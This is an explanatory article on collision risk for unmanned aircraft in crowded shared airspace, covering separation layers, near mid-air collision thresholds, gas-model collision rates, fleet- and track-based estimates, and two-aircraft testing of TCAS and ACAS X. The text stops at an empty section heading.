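# Unmanned Aircraft in Crowded Shared Airspace: How Interaction Among Many Aircraft Changes Collision Risk

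## How aircraft are kept apart and how collision risk is measured

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. Unmanned aircraft range from camera drones weighing a few hundred grams to cargo and surveillance aircraft the size of a conventional aeroplane, though "drone" usually refers to the small ones. They are now entering airspace that airliners, light aircraft and helicopters already use. Aviation's methods for keeping aircraft apart took most of a century to develop, and almost all of them rely on a pilot in the cockpit or an air traffic controller.

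The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the American fleet of small drones (0.55 to 55 pounds) at between 843,000 and 2.8 million in 2024. It expects the fleet of larger unmanned aircraft to grow from 4,314 to 44,740 by the end of 2029. Assuming that nothing holds the industry back, it forecasts that air taxi flights will grow from about 40,000 in the first year of service to 2.8 million within five years. These figures appear in *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers. Collision risk depends more directly on traffic density, the number of aircraft in the air at one moment per unit of area or volume, than on the number of aircraft or flights.

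### Who flies where

Airliners spend most of a long flight between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where controllers keep them on levels 1,000 feet apart. Light aircraft and helicopters fly lower, and drones lower still. According to *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* of the FAA's manual for pilots, a drone under 55 pounds may generally fly up to 400 feet above the ground in uncontrolled airspace, within sight of its operator. In controlled airspace, the operator needs authorization before flying. Civil unmanned aircraft of 55 pounds or more fall under the general flight rules, and each operator needs a certificate that specifies where and how high the aircraft may fly.

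Air traffic controllers direct and separate traffic in controlled airspace, which is found around some airports and at certain altitudes. They don't direct traffic in uncontrolled airspace, but the FAA's rules still apply there, as the FAA's *Airspace 101* explains. In the United States, Classes A to E are controlled and Class G is uncontrolled. Class G extends from the ground up to 700 or 1,200 feet, according to Ohio State University Extension, so over much of the country it contains the whole altitude band that drones use. Most US airports are also in uncontrolled airspace, according to an FAA reference card for drone operators.

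Even in controlled airspace, controllers do not separate all aircraft. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on automated separation, describes the two sets of rules under which pilots fly today. Under instrument flight rules, a controller keeps the aircraft apart from others. Under visual flight rules, pilots look out of the window to keep their aircraft apart from others, except in certain airspace classes where a controller also separates them.

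The lowest airspace has the newest users and the least supervision. On 4 December 2019, a news helicopter flying under visual rules in Class G airspace struck an object over downtown Los Angeles. Aerossurance's *Drone / Helicopter Mid Air Collision over LA City Hall 'Probable' Say NTSB* (2020) reports that US accident investigators concluded the object was probably a small drone.

### The layers of protection

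In its *ATM Operational Concept Document*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

Strategic conflict management happens mostly before take-off. It includes designing routes, limiting how many flights an area accepts at once, and strategic deconfliction, which means removing conflicts between flight plans in advance. Operators of small drones deconflict their flights through software services. Each operator shares the blocks of airspace it intends to use, and where two blocks overlap, the operators resolve the conflict, often before departure. ICAO intends this layer to reduce the work left for the next one to an acceptable level.

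Separation provision means keeping aircraft in flight at least a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. It is a repeated process in which someone, today normally a controller, detects a conflict by projecting the aircraft's paths forward, chooses a solution, passes it on and checks that it works. Resolving a conflict by changing heading, speed or height is usually called tactical deconfliction. Controllers have the flight plans and typically think beyond the first turn to how each aircraft will return to its route. They can handle only a limited number of aircraft. *UAS in the Airspace*, a review of integration research by Neto, Baum and colleagues (2022), notes that in dense traffic the controller's workload is a safer measure of a sector's capacity than the available space, and that unfamiliar aircraft add to that workload. For years authorities avoided this problem by keeping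 unmanned aircraft in segregated airspace.

Under ICAO's concept, the airspace user is responsible by default for keeping its aircraft apart from others, and a controller takes over where safety or the design of the system requires it. In self-separation, each aircraft keeps its own distance from the others without a controller.

Collision avoidance systems act in the last moments before a possible collision, after separation has failed. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the crew and tells them how to avoid the other aircraft. ICAO does not let planners count such equipment when they calculate whether separation is safe enough, so a good collision avoidance system cannot justify a smaller separation minimum.

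Pilots also have a duty to see and avoid other aircraft. This is the main protection under visual flight rules and an extra one for pilots flying on instruments whenever they can see out. Pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft, and they judge for themselves what that means. See and avoid works badly against drones because pilots usually cannot see them until they are too close, so the FAA's guidance makes drone operators responsible for staying away. A proposed US rule has since opened a dispute over who must give way.

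An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to see other traffic, so it relies on detect and avoid, which is equipment and software that find other aircraft and manoeuvre clear of them. Aircraft that broadcast their position, called cooperative traffic, are the easiest to find. Many use ADS-B, a radio system that transmits an aircraft's position and velocity. Aircraft without such a transmitter are legal in much of the low airspace, and to detect them, the unmanned aircraft needs its own sensor, such as a radar or camera. The software also needs a numerical definition of "well clear", which a human pilot would judge. In 2017, a US research panel settled on a working definition of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically between small drones and manned aircraft, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

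Wing and colleagues point out that no automated system yet does the controller's job between the strategic services and detect and avoid, and that no current set of flight rules would authorize one to do it. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are arguing for a new operating mode that would fill it, but their description of detect and avoid matters for any crowded airspace. Current systems work from the other aircraft's present position and track over a short time horizon, with no information about its intended route. They give a heading to turn to, not a complete new route. While an aircraft is making such a turn, its next move is undecided, so it has no plan to share with other aircraft.

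The detect-and-avoid specification from the standards body ASTM (2023) covers unmanned aircraft avoiding manned ones, but leaves avoidance between two unmanned aircraft to future work.

### From conflict to collision

Mid-air collisions are rare, so analysts count the events that come before them. These form a ladder.

| Event | What it means | Distances in use |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the separation minimum | Depends on the minimum and on how far ahead the prediction runs |
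| Loss of separation | Two aircraft actually come closer than the minimum | Often 3 or 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically under air traffic control |
| Near mid-air collision | Two aircraft almost collide | 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically; smaller in many drone studies |
| Collision | Two aircraft touch | None |

The cylinder of air around each aircraft that defines a loss of separation, at 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, has about 37,000 times the volume of the cylinder that defines a near mid-air collision. A simulation that reports thousands of losses of separation may therefore contain no near mid-air collisions. A conflict count is an even weaker measure of collision risk, because the same traffic produces more conflicts when the software looks further ahead.

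CANSO's paper argues against assuming that losses of separation lead to more serious events at a fixed rate. Two aircraft 4.9 miles apart on diverging paths break a 5-mile rule but are in almost no danger, while two that converge fast and turn away at 5.1 miles comply with the rule despite a greater risk of collision. CANSO wants its members to also measure time to conflict, by projecting each pair of aircraft forward as if nobody intervened and ranking encounters by how soon and how close the aircraft would meet.

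*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, traces the history of the near mid-air collision (NMAC). In 1968 an FAA study group set the threshold at 500 feet in any direction. The cylinder of 500 by 100 feet came from a 1983 safety study of TCAS. The TCAS developers based it mainly on the size of airliners, with some rounding for altimeters. Aviation has generally assumed at least ten NMACs for every collision between manned aircraft. Later estimates suggest that the proportion ending in collision is often well below one in ten, so the customary ratio is a weak guide to how often collisions occur.

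For two small drones that cylinder is much too large, because they can pass 300 feet apart with little danger. Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest cylinder that would keep the same one-in-ten assumption. They took drones with wingspans up to 25 feet, drew sizes and miss distances at random, and counted how often the two aircraft would have touched. With a cylinder of 50 feet by 15 feet, they touched about 10 per cent of the time when small drones made up most of the traffic. If larger drones become common, the cylinder would have to grow. The smaller cylinder has about 1/670 of the original's volume, so counts of "near mid-air collisions" in drone studies are not comparable with those in studies of manned aircraft.

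The FAA uses yet another rule for pilot reports, recording an incident when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or when a crew member reports a hazard. Three aircraft that bunch together count as one incident in these records but as three pairs in a simulation. Reports can also be mistaken. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone on approach to JFK airport in New York, but inspections found no evidence of a strike, according to ABC News' *JetBlue flight reports striking drone while landing at JFK* (2026).

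### How safe is safe enough

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that regulators will accept from a given kind of operation. For the high-altitude band where airliners fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) gives it as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. Technical risk, such as that from unnoticed altimeter errors that put an aircraft at the wrong height, may account for at most half of that. The rest is for mistakes, such as a crew climbing without clearance.

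Nobody waits for accidents to check the figure. The agency calculates the technical part from a model that treats aircraft as boxes, which collide when they overlap in length, width and height at once. One form of it, for a given pattern of traffic, is:

N = E × (λx / dx) × Py × Pz × (u / 2λx + v / 2λy + w / 2λz)

N is the expected number of collisions per flight hour. E is the occupancy, the average number of other aircraft near each aircraft, and dx is the distance that counts as near. The λ terms are the dimensions of the box, so E × λx / dx is the chance of overlapping another aircraft lengthwise. Py and Pz are the chances of overlapping sideways and vertically. The bracket uses the relative speeds u, v and w to convert the fraction of time spent in overlap into collisions per hour.

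Analysts calculate occupancy, E, from traffic records. Suppose two parallel tracks each carry aircraft spaced 120 nautical miles apart and flying at 480 knots. In ten hours, 40 aircraft pass on each track, the analysts count 160 neighbouring pairs among the 80 aircraft, and E is 2. The formula does not account for pilots who notice the other aircraft and turn.

For 2024 the agency estimated a total risk of 0.92 × 10⁻⁹, well below the target, in a region that includes Brisbane, Melbourne and Port Moresby. PARMO, which monitors Pacific airspace, estimated that the vertical risk there was above the target in the same year, with 90 reported height deviations totaling 880.5 minutes at the wrong level. Both estimates depend on crews and controllers reporting their errors.

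Most airspace has no such figure. Wing and colleagues note that the aviation community accepts both see-and-avoid and controllers' separation service without having quantified the remaining collision risk. They also leave open what the target should be for automated self-separation. It could be an absolute rate like the one above, or a relative measure like the risk ratio, which compares the chance of a near mid-air collision with and without a safety system.

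If regulators did hold unmanned aircraft to 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, test flights alone could not show that the aircraft met that limit. A fleet would need to fly about 600 million hours without a fatal accident to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 68 years. Counting near mid-air collisions instead, and assuming ten of them for every collision, would cut this to about seven years, but the test would have to start again after any significant change to the avoidance software. Reproducing the traffic would be harder than accumulating the hours, because the densities in question do not exist yet and no regulator would create them just to test collision risk.

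Engineers first use models and simulation to judge the integration of unmanned aircraft into shared airspace. A common tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs and counts how often an event occurs. The results are only as good as the assumptions about how aircraft behave. For example, one widely used US model of manned traffic was built from data on aircraft with individual transponder codes. Weinert and colleagues reported in 2020 that its encounters started no lower than 1,000 feet above the ground, well above where most drones fly.

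In crowded airspace, the assumption that matters most is how aircraft respond to each other. An aircraft that turns away from another in a two-aircraft test has no other traffic to avoid, but among hundreds the same turn may point it at a third aircraft. When the third aircraft also turns, the first aircraft's escape is based on positions and velocities that no longer hold. Collision rates rise steeply with density even when no aircraft reacts, and avoidance is meant to reduce them. Tests with two aircraft cannot show how well avoidance does this as the number of aircraft grows, or whether there is a density at which the manoeuvres start to add to the risk.

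## Collision rates when no aircraft reacts

Traffic is simplest to analyse when every aircraft holds its course regardless of what is in front of it. Analysts use the collision rate such traffic would have, called the unmitigated rate, as a baseline for judging avoidance systems. Most estimates of this rate start from a formula for how often molecules in a gas hit each other. According to *Three-Dimensional Conflict Count Models for Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018), air traffic researchers first used the formula to study collision risk between neighbouring routes over the North Atlantic.

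### The gas model

A simple model has N drones flying straight and level in a volume V of airspace, all at the same speed and each in a random direction. Drone A carries an imaginary frame in front of it, two drones wide and two drones high, and collides with drone B if B's centre falls inside the frame. The area of the frame is the collision cross-section, σ.

In a short time t, the frame sweeps out a tube of volume σ × u × t, where u is the speed of A relative to B. B is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so the chance that it is in the tube is σut/V, and the pair collides at a rate of σu/V. N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions per unit of time is:

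R = N(N − 1)/2 × σ × u / V

The relative speed varies from pair to pair, so u is an average. Two drones that both fly at speed v, on headings that differ by an angle θ, have a relative speed of 2v sin(θ/2). This is zero if they fly the same way and 2v if they meet head-on. Its average over all angles is 4v/π, or about 1.27v.

Drones flying at 15 m/s in a box 10 km long, 10 km wide and 100 m high have a mean relative speed of 19.1 m/s. If each drone is 1 metre wide and 1 metre high, the collision cross-section is 4 square metres, and each pair collides at a rate of 4 × 19.1 / 10¹⁰ per second, or 0.0000275 per hour. Ten drones form 45 pairs and produce about 0.0012 collisions an hour, or one every 800 hours. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs and produce 0.14 an hour, or one every seven hours.

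### How each kind of risk grows

If the number of drones in an airspace grows tenfold, collisions between drones increase about 100-fold, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. The risk to any one drone grows only about tenfold, since it has about ten times as many others to hit. Collisions between drones and manned aircraft also grow tenfold if the manned traffic stays the same.

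The table is for the same box with one light aircraft added, which flies at 50 m/s and is treated as a shape 11 metres wide and 2 metres high.

| Drones in the box | Drone–drone collisions per hour | Collisions per hour for each drone, with other drones | Drone–manned collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.00025 | 0.0066 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.027 | 0.66 |

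With ten drones, most collisions involve the light aircraft, because it is bigger and faster. Above about 50 drones, most collisions are between drones. These endanger only people on the ground, while a collision with the light aircraft may kill those on board. A regulator who looks only at manned aircraft will see risk rise in proportion to drone traffic, while an operator who counts lost drones will see total losses rise much faster.

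Sunil and colleagues tested the gas model against almost three million simulated flights and found that it predicted the number of conflicts accurately. They tested it at the scale of separation minima, with aircraft miles apart, so their result supports how the model counts pairs of aircraft and averages their relative speed. It is weaker evidence about collisions, which depend on the sizes and shapes of aircraft.

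*Effects of Traffic Density on Aircraft Collision Rate in Uncontrolled Airspace* (University of Southampton, 2022) simulates collisions directly, using aircraft that fly in straight lines between random endpoints and never react. Each run supplies one sample for a Monte Carlo estimate of the collision rate at a given density, with a calculated uncertainty. The set-up is close to the gas model, but if the endpoints are spread evenly over a square, the lines between them pass through the middle more often than the edges. That crowding alone raises the collision rate about 40 per cent above the gas model's formula.

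### Where traffic is not random

Real traffic is much less evenly spread than the formula assumes. In general, 1/V becomes ∫p² dV, where p is the probability density of an aircraft's position. The integral is smallest when traffic is spread evenly, so for a given relative speed any crowding raises the collision rate. Suppose all 100 drones in the example flew in the top 10 metres of the box, as they might if every operator chose a height just below the legal ceiling. They would occupy a tenth of the volume, and the rate would rise from 0.14 to 1.4 collisions an hour.

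Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models*, used simulations to relax the gas model's assumptions one at a time. The model assumes that all aircraft fly at the same speed and that their headings, altitudes and positions are evenly spread. Varying the speeds made little difference. At an average speed of 400 knots, the mean relative speed was 509 knots when all aircraft flew equally fast, and between 507 and 512 when their speeds varied. Headings mattered more. Aircraft that mostly fly the same way have a lower relative speed, so the model predicts too many conflicts for them. Other departures from the assumptions made the model miss a substantial share of conflicts. Correcting the formula for the actual distribution of traffic restored its accuracy.

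A busy route raises the collision rate by packing aircraft into a small volume, but lowers it by lining up their headings. *Metrics to characterize dense airspace traffic* compares the effect of shared headings to walking in a crowd. An aircraft crossing the route faces the crowding without the benefit of a shared heading. Figuet, Monstein and Barry (2023) calculate the risk for this case in *Data-Driven Airborne Collision Risk Modelling using a Probability Density Function*, with one aircraft flying through a stream of others whose positions follow a distribution taken from data.

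Airports concentrate traffic even more, because aircraft converge on the same runway and descend through the heights where drones fly. Australian pilots often report other aircraft flying too close in uncontrolled airspace. Three quarters of these reports involve aircraft within 10 nautical miles of an aerodrome without controllers, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator.

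### Estimates from fleet records

The simplest way to bring in real traffic is to keep the random positions and take the number of aircraft from official records. la Cour-Harbo and Schiøler (2019), in *Probability of Low-Altitude Midair Collision Between General Aviation and Unmanned Aircraft*, did this for Denmark, partly at the request of the Danish aviation authority. They consider a single drone flying below 100 metres, out of its operator's sight. For each type of manned aircraft, they multiply four terms:

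p = p(horizontal) × p(vertical) × p(below) × λ

The first term is the rate at which the drone and the aircraft overlap on the map, given by the gas model in two dimensions. The second is the chance that they are at the same height, given that both are below 100 metres. The third is the share of its flying time that the aircraft spends below that height, and λ is a reduction for any avoidance measures. Multiplying the result by the number of aircraft of that type, then adding up nine types from light aeroplanes to parachutes, gives the drone's total risk, which therefore grows linearly with manned traffic.

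One estimate for a small fixed-wing drone with no avoidance measures is about 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour, ten times the 10⁻⁷ cited for comparison as the level of safety for light aviation. The estimate is meant to be within a factor of ten of the true rate.

Balloons account for most of the Danish total, so the result depends heavily on them. Denmark had only 75, each flying an estimated 20 hours a year, but they were assumed to spend 10 per cent of that time below 100 metres, compared with 0.1 per cent for light aeroplanes. Two inspectors at the aviation authority supplied these estimates, and nobody verified them. The calculation also uses a balloon radius of 30 metres and a height of 64 metres. The model named as typical has a radius of about 30 feet, so the units may have been mixed up. An Italian team that later used the same method gave balloons a radius of 9.5 metres and a height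 of 25 metres, which would cut the balloons' contribution to about an eighth.

Milano, Primatesta and Guglieri (2022), in *Air Risk Maps for Unmanned Aircraft in Urban Environments*, applied the method to Italy and added collisions between drones. They counted 13,566 registered drones and assumed that each flew 21 hours a year, so only about 33 would be in the air over the whole country at any moment. Even so, including these collisions roughly doubled the collision rate for the DJI Matrice 600 Pro, a large six-rotor drone, to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

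The Matrice's collision rate rose in scenarios with more drone traffic. With five times as many drones, each flying 50 per cent more hours, it passed 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. In the most extreme case, with 1,000 times as many drones each flying about 100 times as many hours, it reached 0.012 per flight hour, or one collision every 83 flight hours. That case would put more than three million drones in the air at once, or about 11 over every square kilometre of Italy.

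These figures are probably too low for collisions between drones. La Cour-Harbo and Schiøler calculate the area two aircraft cover on the map by adding the areas of two separate discs. Two aircraft touch when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, so the correct area is one disc with the combined radius. The difference is small for a drone and an aeroplane, but for two drones of the same size the two-disc formula gives half the gas model's rate.

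Milano and colleagues use the collision rate to map the risk in Turin. For each square of the map, they multiply the rate by the number of people a falling drone would endanger and by the chance that it would kill them. They use a single collision rate for the whole city, so the map shows where people are exposed but not where drones are likely to meet. In today's traffic, the average risk of death from a mid-air collision is about 19,000 times smaller than the risk from a Matrice that fails on its own and falls. In the most extreme case, the collision risk is about 120 times larger than the failure risk, partly because Milano and colleagues assume that drones will by then fail much less often.

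### Estimates from recorded tracks

Fleet records cannot show how traffic varies by place and time, such as when a valley is full of gliders on a summer afternoon and empty the next morning. *Quantifying Specific Operation Airborne Collision Risk through Monte Carlo Simulation* (Pilko, Ferraro and Scanlan, 2023) uses recorded flights to find where and when manned aircraft fly. Its test case is a possible medical delivery route from Portsmouth to Newport on the Isle of Wight, which a drone would fly at 1,000 feet, near three busy airfields for light aircraft.

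The study used a year of ADS-B positions for southern England from 2019, collected by volunteers' receivers for the OpenSky research network. After cleaning, 44,222 flights remained. The study divided the map into 500-metre squares, counted the flights that crossed each one, and fitted a smooth distribution of flight heights to each. Fitting each square separately allows for traffic that flies low near an airfield and higher elsewhere.

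Aircraft that do not broadcast are missing from such data. A British light aviation group estimated that only about 5,000 of the country's 23,000 sport and recreational aircraft carried transponders, so Pilko and colleagues multiplied every count by about 4.6. This assumes that the missing aircraft fly in the same places as the recorded ones. The researchers suspect this is wrong, because aircraft near busy airspace are more likely to carry transponders, and gliders and paragliders at low heights are less likely to. The factor probably overstates traffic in the busiest areas and may understate it lower down, which is one reason they tested the route at 1,000 feet.

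In each simulation run, the computer places manned aircraft at random according to these distributions and holds them still while the drone flies its route. A collision occurs if an aircraft is within 15 metres horizontally and 6 metres vertically of the drone. The calculated minimum was ten million runs, which took about three hours on a desktop computer. When collisions are much rarer, this brute-force approach becomes impractical and analysts need special methods for simulating rare events.

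| Time of flight | Density used (aircraft per cubic km) | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00, the busiest hour | 0.28 | 0.003804 ± 0.000012 |
| 07:00 | 0.0027 | 0.0000080 ± 0.0000006 |

If every collision kills at least one person, as the authors assume, both rates exceed their target of one death per million flight hours. The afternoon flight's rate is 3,800 times the target and the morning flight's is eight times the target, so they conclude that the route would have to change.

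The uncertainty ranges in the table are narrow because they reflect only the limited number of runs. They leave out the correction for missing aircraft, which changes the result by a factor of up to 4.6, and the choice of density. Pilko and colleagues applied the density of the busiest square on the route to the whole flight, and the average along the route is about a third of that.

The density figure has a more serious problem. It is the number of flights that crossed a square in a year, divided by 365 and by the volume of air above the square, then scaled to the hour. This gives the number of flights that pass through in an hour, but the simulation needs the number present at one moment. A light aircraft at 50 m/s crosses a 500-metre square in about ten seconds, so one flight an hour occupies the square for only 1/360 of the time. If this reading is right, the simulation contains several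 hundred times too much traffic. The simulation also holds the manned aircraft still, which leaves their speed out of the relative speed and might halve the collision rate. Correcting both errors would bring the afternoon rate to around 10⁻⁵, still above the target, while the morning flight would comfortably meet it.

The two results don't fit the gas model either. Under that model, the collision rate for one drone among manned aircraft should be proportional to density, but between 07:00 and 14:00 the density rises 104-fold and the collision rate 477-fold. Chance can't explain the gap, because the uncertainty in the morning figure is only about 7 per cent. One possible cause is that each run must contain a whole number of aircraft, which is a crude approximation when there are very few. Pilko and colleagues do not explain the gap, and two densities are too few to show how the rate varies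 with density. Their validation tests show that the simulated aircraft follow the same distributions as the recorded ones, but do not test the collision rate.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Tool for Computing Unmitigated Collision Risk Using Traffic Density Data* avoids the problem of counting flights because its data include the total time aircraft spent in each block of airspace. The data come from more than 300 American radars, merged so that an aircraft seen by several radars counts once. Radar can also detect aircraft that do not broadcast, although hills and the curve of the Earth hide many of those flying low. The user chooses a region or flight path, along with the time of day, day of the week and month. The tool then calculates the expected number of collisions per flight hour. It can also estimate near mid-air collisions if the user enters a larger volume around the aircraft.

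Recorded tracks are most useful for estimating collisions between drones and manned aircraft, because manned traffic already exists. Estimates of collisions between drones at the densities in the Italian scenarios still rely on the gas model or on invented flight plans. Pilko and colleagues treat their rate as an upper limit, reasoning that avoidance measures could only lower it. That is reasonable for one drone among scattered light aircraft, but not for dense traffic, where avoidance manoeuvres can create new conflicts.

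## Testing collision avoidance systems two aircraft at a time

Engineers estimate how much an avoidance system lowers the collision rate by simulating two aircraft on a dangerous course, once with the system and once without it, in each of hundreds of thousands of different encounters. Such tests have supported the approval of TCAS, the system that airliners carry, since the 1980s. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does much of this work for the FAA, has used them to develop ACAS X, a family of successors to TCAS that includes versions for large unmanned aircraft and small drones.

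### From radar records to simulated encounters

Near mid-air collisions are rare, so testing a collision avoidance system requires many more dangerous encounters than radar has recorded. A computer can generate them from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how two aircraft move in roughly the last minute before they pass each other. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Laboratory built its American models.

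Software turned reports from 130 radars into one smoothed track for each aircraft. For traffic under air traffic control, a filter then picked out pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to become involved. It left out formation flights and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.

When a controller is talking to at least one of the two aircraft, that aircraft has often started to move out of the way before the encounter begins, so their paths are related. The Laboratory modelled these encounters from recorded pairs of tracks. The paths of two aircraft flying under visual rules are not related in this way, so the Laboratory modelled single tracks and combined them at random.

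Both models are dynamic Bayesian networks, sets of linked probability tables. To fill in one table, the software counts how often an aircraft with a given vertical rate, in a given airspace class and altitude band, had each possible vertical rate at the next time step. Other tables cover turns and speed changes. The hard part is deciding which variables to link. In the model of visual traffic, a network with no links needs only 16 numbers but can't capture patterns such as how rarely aircraft combine a fast turn with a fast climb. A fully linked network needs 7.65 million numbers, far more than the data can support. The team scored the candidates by how well they fit the recorded tracks, with a penalty for complexity, and the best one had 9,296 numbers.

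The computer generates each encounter by randomly drawing the starting conditions and then each aircraft's next movement, step by step, until the aircraft have passed. The simulated aircraft can turn or change their climb several times, whereas earlier models allowed one manoeuvre in each dimension. Most encounters drawn this way are harmless, so analysts use importance sampling, in which they draw more of the dangerous ones and then give each a lower weight in the final count to match its real frequency.

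Drones have no comparable radar record. The *Technical Documentation* for the Laboratory's public Airspace Encounter Models lists the unmanned aircraft model as an exception to training on recorded flights. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024) generate small-drone flights from open-source data instead. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Stanford University and the Laboratory, modellers must rely on expert knowledge when there is too little data on a new type of aircraft. Tests of drone systems therefore depend more on assumptions about how the aircraft will fly than tests of TCAS do.

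### Collisions the system misses and collisions it causes

TCAS exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and projects its own path and theirs forward in straight lines. If a collision looks likely within 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The software chooses whichever direction, up or down, leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. Both calculations assume that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g, up to 1,500 feet per minute for a standard climb or descent.

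Analysts calculate the risk ratio by running the same encounters with and without the system, then dividing the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated it from 500,000 encounters drawn from the model of controlled traffic. They also split it into a part from unresolved near mid-air collisions, which happen with or without TCAS, and a part from induced ones, which happen only with TCAS because the advisory moved an aircraft into danger. The European column in the table comes from an earlier study, which used a model of European traffic and included only one of the two changes that made up version 7.1.

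| Equipment and response of the other aircraft | Risk ratio, US model | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, pilot follows the advisory | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% | 2.0% |
| TCAS, pilot ignores the advisory | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% | 20.2% |
| No TCAS, but a transponder that reports altitude | 12.29% | – | – | 22.1% |

Without TCAS, about 310 of every 100,000 encounters in the US model end in a near mid-air collision. If both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow its advisories, about five do, and TCAS causes one of the five. If one pilot ignores the advisory, the number rises to about 30, of which TCAS causes 13. A single overall figure doesn't show how many near mid-air collisions TCAS causes, which matters in crowded airspace because a manoeuvre there has more chances to cause harm.

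The risk ratio also depends on how the aircraft in the test encounters fly. Between 60 and 75 per cent of the aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones. TCAS estimates the other aircraft's climb rate from altitude reports, and the estimate lags when that aircraft starts or stops climbing. Against intruders without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.81 per cent when the intruder flew level and 16.10 per cent when it did not. A drone that stops, climbs and turns while inspecting a roof would be harder for TCAS to handle than either kind of intruder, so a risk ratio measured among airliners is a poor guide to how well the same software would handle drones.

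### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS is a long list of rules, and changing one can affect collision risk in ways that are difficult to predict. ACAS X replaces the list with a table of costs that engineers calculate in advance. Katz and colleagues explain the method, which treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain outcomes.

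For vertical advisories, the state of an encounter is five numbers: the difference in altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Compressing everything horizontal into that one time keeps the table small enough to compute. The engineers then set the costs. A collision costs a great deal, while issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it each costs a little. The computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision and applies the same rule to every state s:

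J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. At each step the costs of the later states are already known, so the computer only has to average them and compare the advisories.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision has a penalty of 1 and an advisory has a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of collision is 0.5 per cent without an advisory and 0.1 per cent with a climb, the expected penalty is 0.005 for doing nothing and 0.011 for climbing, so ACAS X issues no advisory. If the chances are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the expected penalties are 0.05 and 0.015, so it issues a climb advisory. With the real table, when an intruder is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the best choice can be to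 wait until it is clear whether it will pass above or below.

In flight, the sensors never give the exact state, so the software weights the stored costs by how likely each possible state is and picks the advisory with the lowest average. Designers can add further costs at this stage, for example to discourage descents near the ground.

The probabilities in the table account for slow pilots and unpredictable intruders, but not for an intruder that is trying to avoid a collision. The modeled intruder's accelerations are random and average zero. Any coordination between the two aircraft comes from the costs added in flight.

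*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists the versions of the collision avoidance system: Xa for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. The unmanned versions use gentler climbs and descents than Xa and compensate with turns. Testers also adapt the encounters to the aircraft. One set in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) has an aircraft hovering while another passes, lands or takes off.

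The airliner version, ACAS Xa, has gone furthest through approval. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Katz and colleagues report that by 2025 Xa had a revised RTCA standard (DO-385A), an FAA order specifying how manufacturers must build it (TSO-C219), and ICAO guidance in line with both. They name no equivalent FAA order for the unmanned versions. The rules still require TCAS, which will operate alongside ACAS X for years. In July 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* described ACAS X as still in development and testing. Katz and colleagues cited the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington as a reason to extend the system to helicopters through Xr.

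Published risk ratios for the new systems are harder to find than those for TCAS. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both do, which matches the 2009 results for version 7.0. They give no such figure for any version of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which looks for the most likely failures of ACAS X, reports that the system lowers the overall risk more than TCAS does. An air taxi simulation, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), uses a risk ratio of 0.005, about a third of the best TCAS figure in the table above.

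### Two aircraft that react to each other

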